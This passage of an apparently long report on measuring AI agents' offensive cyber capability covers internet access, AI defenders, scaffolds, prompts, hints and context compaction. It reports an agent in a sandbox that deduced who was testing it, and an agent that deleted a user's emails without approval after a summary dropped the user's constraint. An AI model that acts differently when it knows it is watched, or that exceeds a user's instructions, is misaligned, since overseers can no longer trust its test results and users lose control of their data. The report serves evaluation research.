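An online score has the opposite problem, because the agent may find the answers. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agents unexpectedly retrieved published walk-throughs. The risk is mainly on commercial and public ranges, where earlier players may have described the solution. It would be lower on a new, private range like Zero Energy, where the agent could look up how Windows works but not how to beat that particular network.

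Internet access could affect how inventive an agent appears. An agent that needs a program missing from its host can download one if it is online, but offline it has to write its own or repair something similar. The tool-building that impressed AISI may therefore be partly due to the offline setting, particularly if agents on the earlier ranges could download what they needed. The setting can't fully explain it, because the tools also had to work against hardened services.

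Suppose a model completes a range in four of ten online runs, and its successor completes it in six of ten offline runs. The successor is probably better, since it succeeded more often with less help. If the older model had completed six online and the newer one four offline, the results would show very little about which was better. To measure the effect of access, an evaluator has to run the same checkpoint both ways on the same range. Otherwise, scores from before and after a change in the access rules shouldn't be plotted on one trend line.

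An agent's network access can fall between full internet access and none. For example, an evaluator might copy software packages and documentation to a server inside the range, or allow the agent to reach a short list of outside addresses. The profile should state which access the agent had. It should also mention any monitoring that can end a run, and how the evaluator scored runs that ended this way. If the evaluator counts them as failures, a model could score badly for going out of bounds rather than for lacking skill.

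Even an offline host can contain information that the evaluator didn't mean to provide. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can work out who is testing it might behave differently, so evaluators should check the host for such clues as well as checking its network connections.

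### Defenders

Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection. But it had no security operations centre, the team that monitors and responds to alerts in a large company, and no AI system doing that job. An agent could therefore trigger alerts for 15 hours without anyone locking its accounts or disconnecting a machine. According to Diario TI, Haigh thought such attacks would be detectable but warned that detection helps only if the defenders react in time.

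Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the effect of a defender that reacts by running an attacking agent on the same networks with and without an AI defender. They tried three defensive arrangements: one agent on a single machine at a critical point in the network, a separate agent on every machine, and one agent with full administrative access to every machine. The experiments used MHBench, an open-source range platform, and two private scenarios from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for military and government customers.

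| Network | Attacker's result without a defender | Attacker's result with a defender |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | All flags | No flags |
| MHBench, 30 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence scenario | All 16 machines | No machines |
| Company scenario | 11 of 13 machines | About 6 of 13, at a third of the speed |

The MHBench results are for the most effective defensive arrangement. Without defenders, the attacker had captured only 67 of 164 flags (41%) across eight MHBench scenarios, and these two scenarios were among those it could already complete. Choosing them was sensible because a defender can't reduce a score of zero, but the table therefore doesn't describe an average network.

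According to the paper's summary, defenders reduced attacker success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% figure seems to be a share of the undefended result. A 45% reduction from 11 machines leaves about 6, which is 55% of 11 but only 46% of the scenario's 13 machines.

The large drops do not show how the defenders won. In the 60-minute MHBench sessions, the defender based on Claude Opus 4.6 finished its first round of hardening within 4 to 15 minutes. If it closed the weakness the attacker needed, the network had changed by the time the attacker got there. A score of zero would then show that fixing a network stops attacks, which is useful but unsurprising, and would not show that the defender could catch an intruder who was already inside. A profile should therefore record when the defender started, what it was allowed to change, and whether it had to keep the company's services running. A defender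 that has full access to every machine and no services to maintain has a much easier job than most security teams.

The choice of defender also mattered. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried a smaller model, alias2-mini, which companies can run on their own computers. It was a poor attacker, capturing no flags on MHBench and one of 27 on a commercial training range, but as a defender it matched Opus 4.6 on MHBench. In the company scenario, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to replace compromised credentials and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. Recording the setting only as "AI defender present" would have left out these differences.

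These results need replication by people with less at stake. Six of the nine authors work for Alias Robotics, and the smaller model has the company's name. The other three work for CYBER RANGES, whose scenarios are private. Other researchers could repeat the MHBench experiments more easily because that platform is open source.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will remain difficult as AI improves, because attackers and defenders will benefit from the same progress. This would solve a problem evaluators already face, since models beat Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. But it would make scores harder to compare over time. If next year's attacker wins half its runs against next year's defender, a reader can't tell whether attacking ability has grown a lot or not at all. Alias2-mini's results also suggest that attacking and defending abilities need not improve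 together. An evaluator could keep the same defender each year to measure the trend, and run a second set of tests against the best current defender to see how a well-protected network would fare.

Irregular instead tests evasion, among other skills, in short, self-contained challenges. These make it easier to see whether a model has a particular skill, but an agent that can hide one action may still be detected during a long attack. Testing for that requires a range with a working defender.

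### Processor, memory and running time

An agent's host can also limit its score by being too slow or too small. Some tasks in a cyber test, such as analysing a large program or searching through many possible passwords, need a lot of computing power. The model may choose the right command and still fail because the host can't finish running it.

A slow processor matters most when the run has a time limit, as in the 60-minute MHBench sessions. Suppose an agent spends half its time waiting for the model and half waiting for commands to finish. On a host half as fast, each cycle of reply and command takes 1.5 times as long, so the agent completes a third fewer cycles before the session ends. A token limit alone would not penalise the agent for a slower host unless the scaffold stops commands that take too long.

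Memory limits cause more abrupt failures. When a program needs more memory than its container allows, the operating system usually stops it. The agent may see only a short error message and decide that its approach was wrong, and an evaluator reading the transcript could make the same mistake. The profile should give both each machine's guaranteed memory and the limit at which programs are stopped, because these may differ on a busy server.

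A server can become busy because the evaluator runs several attempts at once. The published figures for Zero Energy imply that AISI did this. Its test of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted at most four days, or 96 hours. Six of the 12 runs took at least the median of 15.4 hours each, and the other six took at least 5.3 hours each. The runs therefore took at least 124 hours in total, so some must have overlapped. If those runs shared physical servers, they may have slowed one another down.

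This calls for caution about the running times but gives little reason to doubt the successes. GPT-6 Astra's median run took nearly three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's, but the difference could reflect the speed of OpenAI's servers and the load on AISI's as well as the number of steps each model needed. Token counts are a better way to compare how much work the models did, because waiting for a slow machine doesn't use tokens.

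Long runs are also more likely to hit a technical fault. Leaving out GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run was reasonable because the cause was unrelated to the test. The decision would be harder if an agent had crashed its own host by using up the memory, since either a better-planned attack or a larger machine might have prevented the crash. Evaluators should report such runs separately and, where they can, repeat them with the same checkpoint on a host with more memory. If the agent then succeeds, the original memory limit contributed to the failure.

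## Tools, scaffold and prompt

Two agents running the same model from the same host can get very different scores if one can start a whole stage of an attack with a single request and the other has to write every command. The third entry in a capability profile therefore records the tools an agent could call, the scaffold that ran them and the wording of the prompt.

### How a tool call works

The scaffold sends the model a list of tools, with each tool's name, a short description and the inputs it needs. To use a tool, the model must write its request in a fixed format so that the scaffold can find it in the reply.

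The exchange between model and scaffold can fail for reasons that have little to do with hacking. If the model gets the format slightly wrong, the scaffold may reject a good command. It may also cut off long output before the useful part. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) started with an agent that saw only 500 characters of each command's output, and later raised the limit to 3,500.

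Tools differ in how much of the work they leave to the model:

| Kind of tool | What one call does | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Command shell | Runs a line of text or a short script | Choose and write every command |
| Interactive tool | Sends one instruction to a program that stays open, such as a debugger | Operate the program step by step |
| Specialist security software | Does one technical job, such as listing the services on a machine | Pick the program and its options, then interpret the output |
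| High-level action | Carries out a whole stage of an attack | Decide which stage comes next, and where |

The categories overlap, since an agent usually starts security software from a shell. But high-level actions have a lot of their designers' expertise built in, so a score obtained with them is weaker evidence of what the model knows.

A tool list doesn't strictly limit what an agent can do. Anthropic describes a test from summer 2025 in which a tool built into the scaffold failed and Claude Sonnet 4 got the same result with a different known technique. Agents also don't necessarily use all the tools they have. All the agents in *AgentCyberRange* had the same large collection of security tools, but on web tasks most of them relied on two general-purpose programs, one for sending web requests and one for running Python. Only GPT-5.5 visibly used software for finding hidden pages.

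### What to record

The profile should list the tools with their versions, along with any usage notes the agent received. A model may choose the right program but get its options wrong, and a two-line note could prevent many failed commands. The profile should also give the scaffold's version, because companies often update their coding harnesses and may change the built-in instructions. *AgentCyberRange* does this well, giving the version of each harness (Codex 0.133.0, Claude Code 2.1.150), the model identifier and the service that ran the model. Its tool list is less precise, with example programs for each category but no versions.

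The prompt should appear in full, since a summary like "we asked the agent to solve the task" can leave out a lot of help. One prompt in *CTFusion* (2026), a CTF benchmark, names two installed analysis programs and tells the agent to start by searching the web for techniques and solutions. That instruction gives the same start to models that would have searched without it and models that would not.

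A prompt can also be wrong. Anthropic reports three incidents in which it told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The agent did have access, because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, and it treated the real systems it came across as part of the exercise. The evaluator therefore needs to check that the network matches the prompt's description.

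The prompt's wording also limits what a success shows about a model's behaviour. AISI notes that Mythos Preview carried out its attacks in tests after being explicitly told to. These tests measure ability and don't show whether the model would attack anything unasked.

### AgentCyberRange

*AgentCyberRange*, from a team at Fudan University, is a useful example because it documents most of these settings and varies one of them, the hints. The first of its two task sets contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. The second, called post-exploitation, contains eight imitation company networks with 156 machines, including 43 on an attack path and 113 decoys. In this set, the agent has to get into an entry machine and then spread as far as it can.

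Four of the six models in the test ran in their makers' own harnesses. The other two, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had no such harness and ran in Claude Code. Every agent had Kali's usual tools, some programs for reaching machines deeper in a network, and short notes on using those programs. Agents could also install more software during the run. Web tasks had a limit of 150 steps and network tasks had 500, with a two-hour timeout for both.

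Each agent attempted the tasks at three levels of help. On web tasks, the lowest level gave only the application's address, the next added the addresses of the vulnerable pages, and the highest added the type of flaw on each page. On the networks, the lowest level gave the entry points, the next added a map, and the highest named specific weaknesses. These are the average success rates over three runs at the lowest and highest levels:

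| Model and scaffold | Web, no hints | Web, most hints | Networks, no hints | Networks, most hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 16.1% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 14.5% | 23.9% | 15.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max, Qwen Code | 12.4% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, Claude Code | 8.2% | 20.6% | 12.2% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 8.2% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 14.7% |
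| Kimi 2.6, Kimi Code | 3.0% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 13.0% |

GPT-5.5's network score of 31.7% probably means that it compromised about 13 of 41 target machines, since the single-run percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 41. It can't be the share of networks that GPT-5.5 took over completely, because there were only eight networks. The rates for Opus 4.7 leave out 12 network runs that ended in refusals.

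The hints had a large effect. DeepSeek V4-Pro with the most hints scored higher on web tasks than GPT-5.5 with none, so a reader who saw only those two scores would wrongly rank DeepSeek V4-Pro above GPT-5.5.

The middle level helps to show where the agents got stuck. Telling GPT-5.5 which web pages were vulnerable raised its score from 16.1% to 32.1%, but also telling it the type of flaw added less than a percentage point. Its main difficulty was apparently finding the right page. Without hints, it found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. On the networks, the map made almost no difference to GPT-5.5 (31.7% to 32.5%), and the improvement came when the prompt named the weaknesses. Smaller changes are weaker evidence because results varied a great deal from run to run. Opus 4.7's drop from 15.0% to 10.6% when it received the map, for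 instance, may well be chance.

Even the "no hints" prompt contains advice. The published example for the networks includes a five-step approach, a warning not to spend equal effort on every entry point, and an explanation that reaching many machines usually scores better than gaining full control of one. A score at this level therefore doesn't show whether the model would have come up with that plan itself.

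The prompt may also explain why *AgentCyberRange* found that agents were noisy. The agents repeatedly triggered honeypots (fake services that exist to catch intruders) and left warnings in the logs. The example prompt included instructions to work aggressively and keep moving, but none to avoid detection, so the noise could come from those instructions or from a weakness of the models. A second set of runs with an instruction to stay hidden would help show which.

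### Separating the model from the scaffold

GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 16.7 points on the networks without hints. It is tempting to conclude that GPT-5.5 is the better attacker, but GPT-5.5 ran only in Codex and Opus 4.7 only in Claude Code. If S(m, s) is the score of model m in scaffold s, with everything else fixed, then the lead is

S(GPT, Codex) − S(Opus, Claude Code)
= [S(GPT, Codex) − S(GPT, Claude Code)] + [S(GPT, Claude Code) − S(Opus, Claude Code)].

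The first bracket is how much GPT-5.5 gains from using Codex instead of Claude Code. The second is its lead over Opus 4.7 when both use Claude Code. Both brackets contain S(GPT, Claude Code), which the benchmark didn't measure. If that score were 25%, the scaffold would account for 6.7 points of the overall lead and the model for 10, but if it were 15%, the scaffold would account for essentially all of the lead.

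A crossed design, which runs each model in each scaffold, would supply the missing number. It would also test Opus 4.7 in Codex, which would show whether Codex is better for both models or just suits GPT-5.5. The three models that shared Claude Code are easier to compare with one another, but the comparison is still imperfect because Anthropic built Claude Code for its own models.

The main objection to crossing models with scaffolds is the money and time it takes. Six models in four scaffolds make 24 pairs instead of six. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Incalmo* that testing nine attack systems with ten models on all 40 of their networks, five times each, could cost $270,000 and take 937 days of running time. Running tests in parallel can save time but not money. Evaluators can check the most important comparison without the full grid by running the top two models in each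 other's scaffolds, which would add only two pairs.

There is also a good reason to test the pairs of model and scaffold that *AgentCyberRange* chose. People who use GPT-5.5 for programming can get it in Codex, so that pair is close to a product an attacker could have. The result is fine as a measurement of that product, but the profile has to name both the model and the scaffold.

The benchmark also tested PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for penetration testing, on some tasks that every other agent had failed without hints, and PentestGPT-V2 failed them too. This suggests that a specialist scaffold doesn't remove the hardest obstacles, such as searching a compromised machine for information that gives access to the next one. But modest improvements are unlikely to show up on tasks this hard, so a specialist scaffold might still have raised the score on the others.

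### Earlier ablations

An ablation changes or removes one part of a system and repeats the test. Several older studies ablated scaffolds, mostly using models now far behind the best.

Abramovich and colleagues introduced interactive tools for capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks in their 2024 agent, EnIGMA. It solved 72 of the 100 tasks in InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of high-school-level exercises. The benchmark's creators had solved 40 with GPT-4, so interactive tools looked like an important advance.

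Turtayev and colleagues then solved 81 of 85 tasks without interactive tools. Their agent used GPT-4o in an ordinary Kali shell, reasoned before each command, and got a plan from a second model, o1-preview. They had removed 15 tasks, most of which depended on internet resources that were no longer available. Even if all 15 counted as failures, the agent's 81 out of 100 would beat EnIGMA's 72. However, it had five attempts at each task, and the two studies differed in several other ways. The comparison shows that an agent can do well on these tasks without interactive tools, but not whether the tools helped EnIGMA. Establishing that would require testing EnIGMA with and without them.

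The more striking result is how far one model's score moved. In the original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt each and 43 with ten. The finished agent, still using GPT-4o to write its commands, solved 81 with five. Turtayev and colleagues then changed one setting at a time:

| Change to the finished agent | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| Plan from GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 |
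| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra software installed | 78 |
| Commands stopped after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Original method of reading the model's commands | 73 |
| GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

Changing the method of reading commands affected the score almost as much as replacing the model with a much smaller one. Most of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance. They probably also understate what each part contributed, because an agent with five attempts can often make up for a missing tool or a bad plan. The losses from the six changes that kept GPT-4o as the main model add up to 23 tasks, whereas the finished agent solved 38 more tasks than the original scaffold did with ten attempts.

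Some of the success may have come from memorized flags. When Turtayev and colleagues told the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right. They thought seven of these were easy, but a version of the agent running GPT-3.5 Turbo also sometimes produced flags from other tasks when it got stuck. They suspected that the training data for OpenAI's GPT models included part of the benchmark, but could not confirm it. A benchmark on which an agent scores 95% also leaves almost no room to measure whether interactive tools would help a newer model.

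### High-level actions in Incalmo

Singer and colleagues found a much larger gap on whole networks. They built MHBench, a set of 40 imitation networks with 22 to 50 machines each, and tested Claude Sonnet 4 on them in two ways. In one, the model wrote shell commands, guided by a prompt the team wrote with an expert from a leading AI company. In the other, it used Incalmo, a system that offers five high-level actions: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search for information and take data out. Ordinary code turned each request into commands.

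Sonnet 4 reached at least one important target in 3 of the 40 networks with the shell and in 37 with Incalmo. This is a generous measure of success, since one target in any of five attempts was enough. The agent with Incalmo captured every target in only nine networks, but the shell agent never captured more than 24% of the targets in a network.

The shell agents' logs help explain the gap. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of what the agents did was irrelevant to the attack, and they got the commands wrong for 6% to 41% of their tasks. Incalmo reduced both problems by giving the model fewer options and reliably carrying out the ones it chose. It also kept a record of the network outside the model's context for the model to consult.

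To find out which parts of the system mattered, Singer and colleagues repeated the test with ten models on ten of the networks. With the full system, each model succeeded on six to nine networks. When the team replaced the five high-level actions with 19 lower-level ones, no model succeeded on any network. When they instead removed access to the network record and to suggested attack routes, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. The scaffold mattered more than the model, at least among the models tested. The team had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models and GPT-5 because their safeguards blocked the attacks.

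Of these studies, this one comes closest to a crossed design, because Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro all ran with both the shell and Incalmo on the same ten networks. But Incalmo also automated much of the work the test was supposed to measure. Comparing runs on one of the networks, Anthropic notes that the toolkit handled exploitation automatically, so the model needed no security knowledge at that stage. When Singer and colleagues replaced all of Incalmo's coded actions with agents running Sonnet 3.5, the system failed on all three networks they tried. Anthropic also says that some of the tools were designed with these research scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need new ones to threaten real networks. Reporting that Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of 40 networks is therefore misleading without the name of the toolkit.

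The gap has narrowed since then, because newer models need less help. Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* quotes Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 4.5 can succeed on a minority of the networks using only standard tools. In Anthropic's example, Sonnet 3.5 stopped at the first stage when it had just a shell, while Sonnet 4.5 identified the weakness that Incalmo had previously supplied. Similarly, in AISI's tests, Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones with Kali's tools and a plain scaffold.

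Success on a minority of networks is still well short of 37 out of 40, though. Anthropic's comparison shows that models have become less dependent on the toolkit, but because it leaves out Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo, it doesn't show how much the toolkit would still add. For the strongest models, the toolkit might add very little on easy networks and a lot on hard ones.

### Elicitation effort

A finished scaffold doesn't show how much work went into it. One team may use its first prompt while another spends weeks reading failed runs and fixing the problems, yet their agents could look equally simple. Turtayev and colleagues' agent had a plain design, but its score rose over several weeks as they changed the prompts and installed programs that the model had tried to use.

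In Project Naptime, a Google security team redesigned the agent for some of the tests in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta. Scores rose from 5% to 100% on one kind of memory error and from 24% to 76% on a harder kind, so the original scores were far below the limit of what models could do.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much a small computing budget could improve an agent. They started with Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, which solved an average of 58% of a 36-task InterCode-CTF test set in a single attempt. They then allowed eight hours on one H100, an AI processor, costing less than $36, and used this budget for five kinds of improvement: more attempts, more rounds per attempt, revised prompts, extra training and a redesigned workflow. The agent had to improve without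 a stronger model or outside information.

The best method, revising the prompt after failures, improved the score by more than 40% in relative terms, from 58% to at least 81%. Part of the gain came from retrying, because the starting figure counts single attempts and the improved one counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The method also depends on being able to start afresh after each failure. An evaluator can reset a cyber range, but an attacker may not get a second chance at a real company that has locked the account. The test also used a small set of easy tasks and a model that is now old. The result is good evidence that a search for better settings that takes little compute can matter, but only weak evidence of how much it would matter for a current model on a difficult range.

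Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep raising the limits on attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and publish evidence that it has. It is harder to show this for prompts and tools, because there is always another prompt to try. A profile can at least state how many people worked on the scaffold and for how long, how much compute they used, and whether the last few changes still helped. It should also list the tasks used for tuning. Wei and colleagues kept 54 tasks for development and tested on 36 others, so that extra training and workflow changes could not simply adapt the agent to the test. Turtayev and colleagues seem to have improved their agent on the same tasks they reported, which makes their 95% score a less reliable guide to its performance on new tasks.

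### A shared scaffold or a tuned one

Evaluators disagree about how much to tune the agents they test. Using one simple scaffold for every model takes little work, is easy to repeat and makes it harder to favour one model by accident. If the scaffold stays the same for two years, a rising score can't be due to scaffold improvements. But Turtayev et al. and Wei et al. argue that weakly tuned tests underestimate the danger, since attackers can modify their agents too. *AgentCyberRange* also acknowledges that stronger tools or prompts tailored to each system might raise the rates it reports.

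Comparing two models in a shared scaffold is fair only if the scaffold keeps both about equally far below the best scores they could reach on that range. Otherwise, the measured gap between the models is off by the difference between their shortfalls. A scaffold designed around one company's models may not meet this condition. GLM-5.1, for example, was tested in Claude Code and might have scored higher in a scaffold built for it.

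If a team spends a month tuning for one model and a day for another, the difference in scores mostly reflects the tuning time. Tuning can also go so far that the scaffold's code does the hacking, as Incalmo's partly did. The result is still relevant to risk, because an attacker could use the same code, but the danger then comes largely from the toolkit, and withholding a particular model would do little to reduce it. In Singer and colleagues' tests, even small models succeeded with Incalmo.

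The tuned score matters more to a government deciding whether a new model is dangerous, because a low score from an untuned agent provides little reassurance. The simple scaffold is still worth running first, because if the model completes the range with a shell and a one-paragraph prompt, as the best models increasingly can, the evaluator doesn't need to tune the agent. If the model fails, the evaluator should tune the agent and publish both scores, with a record of the work done to raise the second.

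## Memory: context window, summaries and stored notes

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the goal, the agent's earlier commands and their output each time. The model can't use anything the scaffold leaves out. The fourth entry in a capability profile therefore records how the agent's memory works.

An agent can have three kinds of memory. The context window holds the text the model can read in the current call. Summaries and notes preserve information within a run after the original text has left the window. Stored files can also carry information from one run into the next, which an evaluator usually wants to prevent.

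An agent with a large context window can still have a poor memory. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI agents for penetration testing, warns that models easily overlook material in the middle of a long text even when all of it fits. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes context rot, in which a model reasons less well as its input grows. An agent might therefore do better with a good short summary than with its entire history.

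### The arithmetic of a long run

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, enough to fill a 200,000-token window 365 times. If AISI counted tokens as it usually does, most of that total was text the model reread at each call.

Suppose each command and its output add 1,000 tokens to the history. The first call processes 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000, and so on, so after n calls the total is

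1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 500 × n(n + 1).

After 130 calls, the history is 130,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 8.5 million tokens in total. Doubling the number of calls doubles the length of the history and roughly quadruples the number of tokens processed.

With a 200,000-token window and no compaction, this agent would have to stop after 200 calls and 20 million tokens, so most of a 100-million-token budget would go unused. Compaction lets the run continue and also makes the next calls cheaper, because the model has less to reread. The table shows what 73.1 million tokens would buy if each compaction left a 5,000-token summary:

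| Compaction starts at | Calls | Compactions |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 tokens | about 1,090 | 8 |
| 180,000 tokens (90% of a 200,000-token window) | about 820 | 4 |
| 900,000 tokens (90% of a million-token window) | about 380 | 0 |

The agent with the largest window keeps a complete record but can issue only about a third as many commands as the one that compacts earliest. The real numbers depend on how much output each command produces, but the trade-off applies to any run with a token budget. It also complicates comparisons between models, because if every model compacts at 90% of its own window, a model with a larger window gets fewer calls from the same budget. Compacting every model at the same token count avoids this but leaves much of the larger window unused.

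### Context compaction step by step

AISI runs its agents with Inspect, its open-source evaluation software. McFadyen and colleagues used Inspect's default method of writing summaries but set their own trigger of 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window they tested. They describe the protocol for the earlier cyber runs as "near-identical", so the runs on The Last Ones probably used much the same setup.

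AISI's *Compaction*, part of the Inspect documentation, explains the process:

1. Inspect keeps track of how many tokens it is sending to the model.
2. As the count approaches the trigger, Inspect warns the model to save important information in note files. This happens only if the evaluator has given the agent a tool for writing them.
3. A model reads the history and writes a summary. The default prompt asks for an overview of the task, its current state, important discoveries, next steps and any other context worth preserving.
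4. Inspect keeps the system message and the original input word for word, and replaces the rest of the conversation with the summary.
5. The agent continues. At the next compaction, Inspect finds the existing summary and summarises from that point on.

The agent's own model writes the summary unless the evaluator chooses another model. A cheaper model would save money, but the score would then partly depend on how well that model kept the important details. Inspect still stores the full history, so an evaluator can later compare each summary with the text it replaced.

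Inspect's compaction starts by default when the context reaches 90% of the window. The recommended setting uses the provider's own compaction service where Inspect supports one and writes a summary otherwise. A closed model and an open-weight model could therefore have different memory systems under the same configuration. Other options delete old command output or drop the oldest messages without summarising them, so "compaction on" is too vague for a profile.

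### What a summary can lose

The model has to write the summary before it knows what it will need later. Tirmazi and colleagues show that this sets a limit on how short some summaries can be. Suppose the agent has a list of N items from U possible ones, and must later be able to say whether any given item was on it. If two different lists produced the same summary, the agent would give the same answers for both, and some of those answers would be wrong for one of them. Each possible list therefore needs its own summary, which requires at least

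log₂ C(U, N) ≥ N log₂(U / N)

bits, where C(U, N) is the number of possible lists. When U is much larger than N, this is about as much space as the list itself takes up.

Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service on a list of 15,000 web addresses, using Claude Opus 4.8. They told the model in advance that it would only have to say whether particular addresses were on the list. Its summaries were about 1,800 characters long and mostly described the kinds of address it had seen. Working from these summaries, the model got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the answers wrong in three runs, no better than guessing. With the full list still in its context window, it got 2% wrong.

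A range as small as The Last Ones rarely needs such a long list. With 20 machines and about 65,000 numbered ports on each, a network service could be running in any of 1.3 million places. By the formula above, recording which 100 of them are in use takes at least 1,368 bits, or 171 bytes. Even written as ordinary text, the list would fit easily in a 5,000-token summary. If such a summary omits an important service, the cause is probably how the model selected what to keep rather than a lack of space.

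An agent on a range can also repeat a scan to recover what the summary left out, though this uses some of its budget. The reason for abandoning a route is harder to recover, so the agent may try the same dead end again. Repeated compaction makes this more likely because each summary builds on an earlier one, and information missing from that one doesn't come back by itself. Tirmazi and colleagues note Codex's warning to users that multiple compactions can make the model less accurate.

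Summaries can also drop instructions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user told it to. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to carry on, such as "continue", that did not approve any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards.

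The summary kept the user's constraint in 25 sessions and lost it in 75. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 (8%) and 28 of the 75 (37%), so losing the constraint probably made deletions much more likely. But the "continue" message came only after compaction and may have caused some of the deletions. When the message also repeated the constraint, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary could also misstate the task. One summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails.

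Wang and colleagues then inserted constraints into long records of chats, tool use and online research, and checked whether they survived a single compaction. The compaction methods kept 17% of them on average, but results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini kept as few as 6.7% in one set of records and as many as 98% in another. In a separate test on 126 constraints that already appeared in real software tasks, the best method kept 28.6%. More constraints survived in shorter histories, and the better methods kept around 90% at 10,000 tokens in the tool-use records. Having a small model keep a separate list of the user's constraints preserved more than 90% even in the long records.

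These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to AISI's range tests, because the summary in Wang and colleagues' tests replaced the user's messages as well, while Inspect preserves the original input. A rule in the opening prompt, such as an order to stay inside the range, should therefore survive every compaction. On a range, the rules most at risk are those the agent learns later, perhaps from an evaluator's message during the run or a document on a server. If an agent breaks a rule late in a run, the evaluator should check whether the rule was still in the model's input before concluding that the model ignored it.

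The results also don't show when to compact. Shorter histories lead to better summaries, but compacting earlier means summarizing more often, and Wang and colleagues did not measure the combined loss over a whole session.

### Agents with a memory module

Some agents have memory systems designed for penetration testing. *APT-Agent* (2026) keeps a compact log of each attack stage, including the exact commands, and gives the model the log for the current stage instead of a summary. The paper found that storing whole transcripts was noisy and used too many tokens. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) arranges the agent's findings in a tree, so the scaffold can retrieve the branch for the current target.

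Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the agent PACEagent for *PACEbench*, their benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. The agent first surveys the network, then analyses what it finds, then exploits weaknesses. Its memory module logs all the model's thoughts and actions and their results, and a separate model condenses the log to fit the main model's context window.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the main model, PACEagent scored 65.2% higher than CAI, an existing open-source agent, and used 28% more tokens. The 65.2% figure is uncertain, because combining the gains reported for each part of the benchmark, using the benchmark's own weights, gives an improvement of about 85%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the agents had different workflows and tools too, and Liu and colleagues mainly credit those for the improvement.

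Other results from Liu and colleagues suggest that memory can affect scores. The DeepSeek and Qwen models often exceeded their context limits and stopped before finishing the longer tasks. However, these were 2025 models, and Liu and colleagues also attribute the open models' low scores to limited ability and safeguards.

None of these range studies isolates the effect of memory on the score. McFadyen and colleagues used compaction in every condition of their main experiment, so they had no runs without it for comparison. Singer and colleagues came closer when they removed Incalmo's record of the network, but they removed its suggested attack routes at the same time. The difficulty extends to scaffolds in general, and AISI acknowledges in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it cannot precisely separate the contribution of scaffold design from that of the model.

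A direct test would run the same checkpoint on the same range with different memory settings, such as summaries alone and summaries plus a note file. These settings change how many tokens each call uses, so the evaluator would need to compare the agents both at the same token total and after the same number of calls. Otherwise, a better score might come from the extra commands that a shorter history allows.

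### Notes kept between runs

An evaluator who repeats a test ten times to estimate a success rate normally assumes that each run starts fresh. Notes left over from an earlier run break that assumption. *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of security risks from stored notes, explains that Claude Code and Codex can keep lasting information in workspace files. The agent can read and change these files, so it can learn from one session to the next.

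Suppose an agent completes a range 30% of the time from a fresh start, but 90% of the time once it has notes from a successful run. Ten fresh runs would produce three successes on average, while ten consecutive runs with shared notes would produce about seven, even if notes from failed runs didn't help. Reporting 70% as the success rate would overstate how well the agent does on a network it has never seen. Notes can also lower a score if an early run records a false conclusion and later runs rely on it.

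Carry-over is reasonable to test, since a real attacker can keep notes too. Wei and colleagues allowed something similar when they revised the agent's prompt after each failure. But the evaluator should report such a test as a sequence ("first success on the fourth run, with notes from the first three") and estimate the success rate from separate runs that each start fresh.

Resetting the range doesn't necessarily erase the agent's notes, which may be on the host or elsewhere in the evaluator's system. *Bad Memory* distinguishes notes that the agent is told to keep from memory that the harness manages in a hidden folder. An evaluator who deletes only the visible notes could leave the hidden memory in place. The range also needs a reset, because a password that the agent changed or an account it created would help the next run even if the agent remembered nothing.

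### What to record

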